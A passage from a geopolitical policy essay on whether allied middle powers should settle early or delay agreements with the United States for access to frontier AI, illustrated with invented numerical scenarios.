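South Korea signed the American documents but put off commitments that would have cost it business in China. *Brokerage in the Black Box*, which includes South Korea as one of three cases, explains why a government might delay on purpose. Tran argues that nobody yet knows whose technology will prevail, which regulations will become global norms, or which alignments will secure chips and markets in the long run. A state that commits too soon could be stuck with technology it can't easily replace and rules incompatible with everyone else's.

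Delay gained South Korea two years of nearly undisturbed chip business in China, but it then had to accept worse terms. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips there with American equipment. In 2023 Washington let them keep supplying those factories without separate licences. This permission had no end date, but it lasted little longer than a short agreement would have. In August 2025 Washington announced that it would withdraw the permission at the end of the year, and it later replaced the permission with approvals for 2026 alone.

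South Korea's leverage may have grown over the same period, because AI processors need more and more of the high-bandwidth memory it makes. The yearly rule assumed that the early package stayed at 100 until the lead arrived, but an ally whose product is becoming scarcer may be able to get better terms later. If it could get a package worth 110 by waiting a year, waiting would be the better choice as long as the yearly chance of a lead was below about 21 per cent, compared with 8 per cent if the terms stayed the same.

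Tran also thinks delay can bring influence. The United States and China can't verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, so a technically able country with ties to both might test and certify systems for them. But this works only while the two powers are roughly balanced. If the United States gained a decisive lead and could get its way against everyone, it would have little use for a broker, and South Korea would lose this influence in the case it has most reason to fear.

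Hedging can also make the leader trust an ally less. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports American concern that Mythos had gone to partners with close links to China, apparently a reference to a South Korean telecoms company. Two days after the cut-off, officials in Seoul were still "investigating the facts", according to Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*. Two days is too short for a full response, but a government that relies on waiting has to be able to react quickly when the wait ends.

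### Acting together

An ally might wait more safely if it works with other allies. Brookings argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep a real choice of technology. The boldest idea, Leicht's plan for allied democracies to build their own frontier models, is still a proposal, which Reed describes.

Governments have been more cautious. European allies complained about access before the NATO summit in July, but Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected the issue to barely feature on the official agenda. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reports that in October Britain was preparing to call for international regulation of AI and tougher security. Those measures would address shared dangers but might not give anyone better access. The November accord on supply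 chains brought several governments together, but the United States was one of them.

Allies that bargain for access as a group may each be tempted to settle separately, a difficulty that a group campaigning for regulation does not have. The G7 has discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced systems. Under that scheme, each ally would gain by being among the first that Washington trusted, even if all of them would do better by holding out for common terms. In October, Britain secured an individual gain of this kind by recovering testing rights for its own institute.

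A coalition should make its members more patient only if it improves the late terms more than the early ones. If it raised the late package in the invented example from 40 to 60 and left the early one at 100, the threshold for settling now would rise from 0.29 to 0.38. If it added 20 to both packages, the threshold would not change. A coalition that expects to break up once the United States has a decisive lead should therefore use its strength early.

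### Pressing early and signing early

In a plan for middle powers published by Forethought, Davidson argues that allies should press the United States constantly, because the longer they wait, the further ahead it will be and the less they will be able to demand. He says they should insist on the same commercial terms that American companies get and comparable access for their armed forces.

Davidson's argument is strongest as advice about asking. A government gives up little by asking for access, or to see the specifications of models the American government uses, but signing a deal requires concessions it may later regret. Davidson acknowledges that alerting more governments to superintelligence could speed up its development. Constant pressing could also teach American officials to value what they are being asked for. In the earlier example of differing forecasts, the ally got its best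 terms from a leading country that still doubted it would gain a decisive lead, and a government that rations AI models has probably begun to lose such doubts.

Davidson also assumes that allied leverage is already shrinking. Leverage from knowledge can shrink very fast, as Britain found in 1942, but leverage from memory chips and lithography machines may grow for some years, until American substitutes are close.

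Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy start from the uncertainty and describe four scenarios, called "Chokepoint World", "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the best models are far better than cheap alternatives. A few companies hold systems that others can't copy, and American security agencies push to limit who may use them. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy see the beginnings of such a regime in the June restrictions.

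The invented example can show how much the timing depends on the scenario. The chances in the next table are arbitrary, like the example's other numbers. As before, the ally loses 15 points by settling, and the early package is worth 100 if a decisive lead comes. The last column assumes that the leader delivers 30 of those 100 points in advance.

| Progress and gap | Chance of a decisive lead | Late package (g) | Chance of being honoured (h) | Settling now | Waiting | Settling now with 30 delivered |
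|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast, large gap | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 9 | 0 | 19.8 |
| Slow, large gap | 0.4 | 80 | 0.6 | 9 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
| Fast, small gap | 0.1 | 40 | 0.6 | −9 | 0.9 | −7.8 |
| Slow, small gap | 0.05 | 80 | 0.6 | −12 | 1.7 | −11.4 |

If a deal consists only of promises, settling now is better only in the scenario in the first row. An ally that thinks the other three scenarios equally likely should settle if it gives the first a probability above about 51 per cent. If the ally receives 30 points in advance, a probability of about 26 per cent is enough. Governments that disagree about the future could therefore all accept a deal with early delivery, even though half of them would refuse one made only of promises.

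Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy advise governments to keep their options open but not to wait for total clarity. The two pieces of advice are consistent if they apply to different decisions. Their examples of bets that paid off are Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s and China's in electric vehicle infrastructure in the 2010s. Both were domestic investments that took many years and left the government free to choose its partners later. An agreement with an AI leader may close off choices, so the case for patience is stronger for such agreements.

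Both examples are also successes, and plenty of governments have lost money on industries that never became important. But the examples do show that Taiwan could not have waited until the 2020s to find out whether the world needed its chips.

### Dependence and the right to leave

Caffarra disputes that an ally gains security by tying itself to American AI early. Leicht has proposed joint ventures in which American developers would supply models and European manufacturers would supply industrial data and expertise, so that each side would need the other too much to exploit it. Caffarra answers that the important question is who controls the combined system once a factory runs on someone else's model. She thinks Europe has already lost this contest in cloud computing, and that the joint ventures would only move the dependence "from the cloud into the factory".

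If she is right, the example understates how much an ally loses by settling early. An ally that hands over its industrial data and lets its own software suppliers disappear may lose 35 points by settling early, while a late agreement would still lose it 15. It should then settle early only if it puts the chance of a decisive lead above about 0.69. Someone who shares her doubt that frontier models are the key to Europe's economy would put that chance far lower and would not settle early.

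Her objection is weaker against an agreement that does not involve factories, such as one that exchanges chipmaking equipment for cyber defences. It also applies to allies that sign nothing. A German manufacturer can build its production around an American model without any treaty, and it will then depend on that model even though no government asked for anything in return. Caffarra's remedy is for Europe to build its own computing infrastructure. That would reduce the dependence, but Europe would still have to decide what to buy from the Americans while building it.

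*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), the Chatham House paper on national AI strategies, treats alignment with an AI superpower as one of four approaches open to middle powers. Alignment is less risky if the ally can reverse it. Suppose the ally could leave the agreement if no decisive lead came and recover 8 of its 15 points, for example by buying equipment from other countries again. The threshold for settling now would fall from 0.29 to about 0.16, making it reasonable to commit earlier.

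Such a clause needs to let the ally leave and to guarantee it notice before the United States cuts it off. The June order took effect at once. Even 60 days' notice would have let foreign hospitals and power companies finish urgent repairs and move their work to other models. Washington would surely insist on an exception for emergencies, and it might have called June an emergency. The ally could ask for compensation whenever Washington used the exception, so that it could not be used for free.

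The formal right to leave is of little use, though, if leaving means shutting down the factory. Caffarra's argument and the case for exit terms both imply that the ally has to keep its own data, its own engineers and at least one other supplier for as long as the agreement lasts.

### Steps that pay in every scenario

Some measures make sense before an ally decides whether to sign anything. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy think the best is to find or strengthen a position in the supply chain that others can't easily replace. They think this would be valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. The position improves the terms of a settlement if a decisive lead is coming, and otherwise still gives the country a profitable export. But it could be a poor investment if the government pays too much or picks a product that AI soon makes obsolete.

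Adopting AI quickly is another option. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can win the race to adapt frontier AI to their own economies and governments. Davidson adds that the more these countries use American models, the more an AI company loses if Washington makes it cut them off. But heavy use also makes a cut-off more harmful to the ally, and events in June showed that a company's losses may not stop the government from ordering one.

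Allies should adopt AI in a form that can survive an interruption. A Canadian ministry could use the best American model every day and keep an open-weight one ready on its own computers. The best open models are about three months behind on general tasks, so an interruption like June's would then be a nuisance for most offices. Cyber defence is harder to protect, because a lag of a few months can be dangerous there. While an ally has access to frontier models, it should use them to repair its software as fast as it can, starting with the software that runs its power grid and hospitals. The repairs are useful whether or not anyone ever gains a decisive lead.

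Testing skills are useful in every scenario too. Staff who can evaluate AI models help a government choose the right one in a slow, competitive market and notice a power shift in a fast-moving market. An ally without Britain's early access can train these staff on open-weight and public models, which Washington can't suddenly withhold. They would see less than the British institute does, but the government would still have them when access returned.

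Finally, an ally can ask Washington whether companies may share new models with allied governments and who decides, both of which Conner found unclear. It could request a written answer, a named office to call and a minimum notice period for hospitals and utilities. The ally can ask for all of this without believing in superintelligence or giving up trade with anyone. If Washington refuses even these requests, the ally learns something about h before it makes concessions in return for a larger promise.
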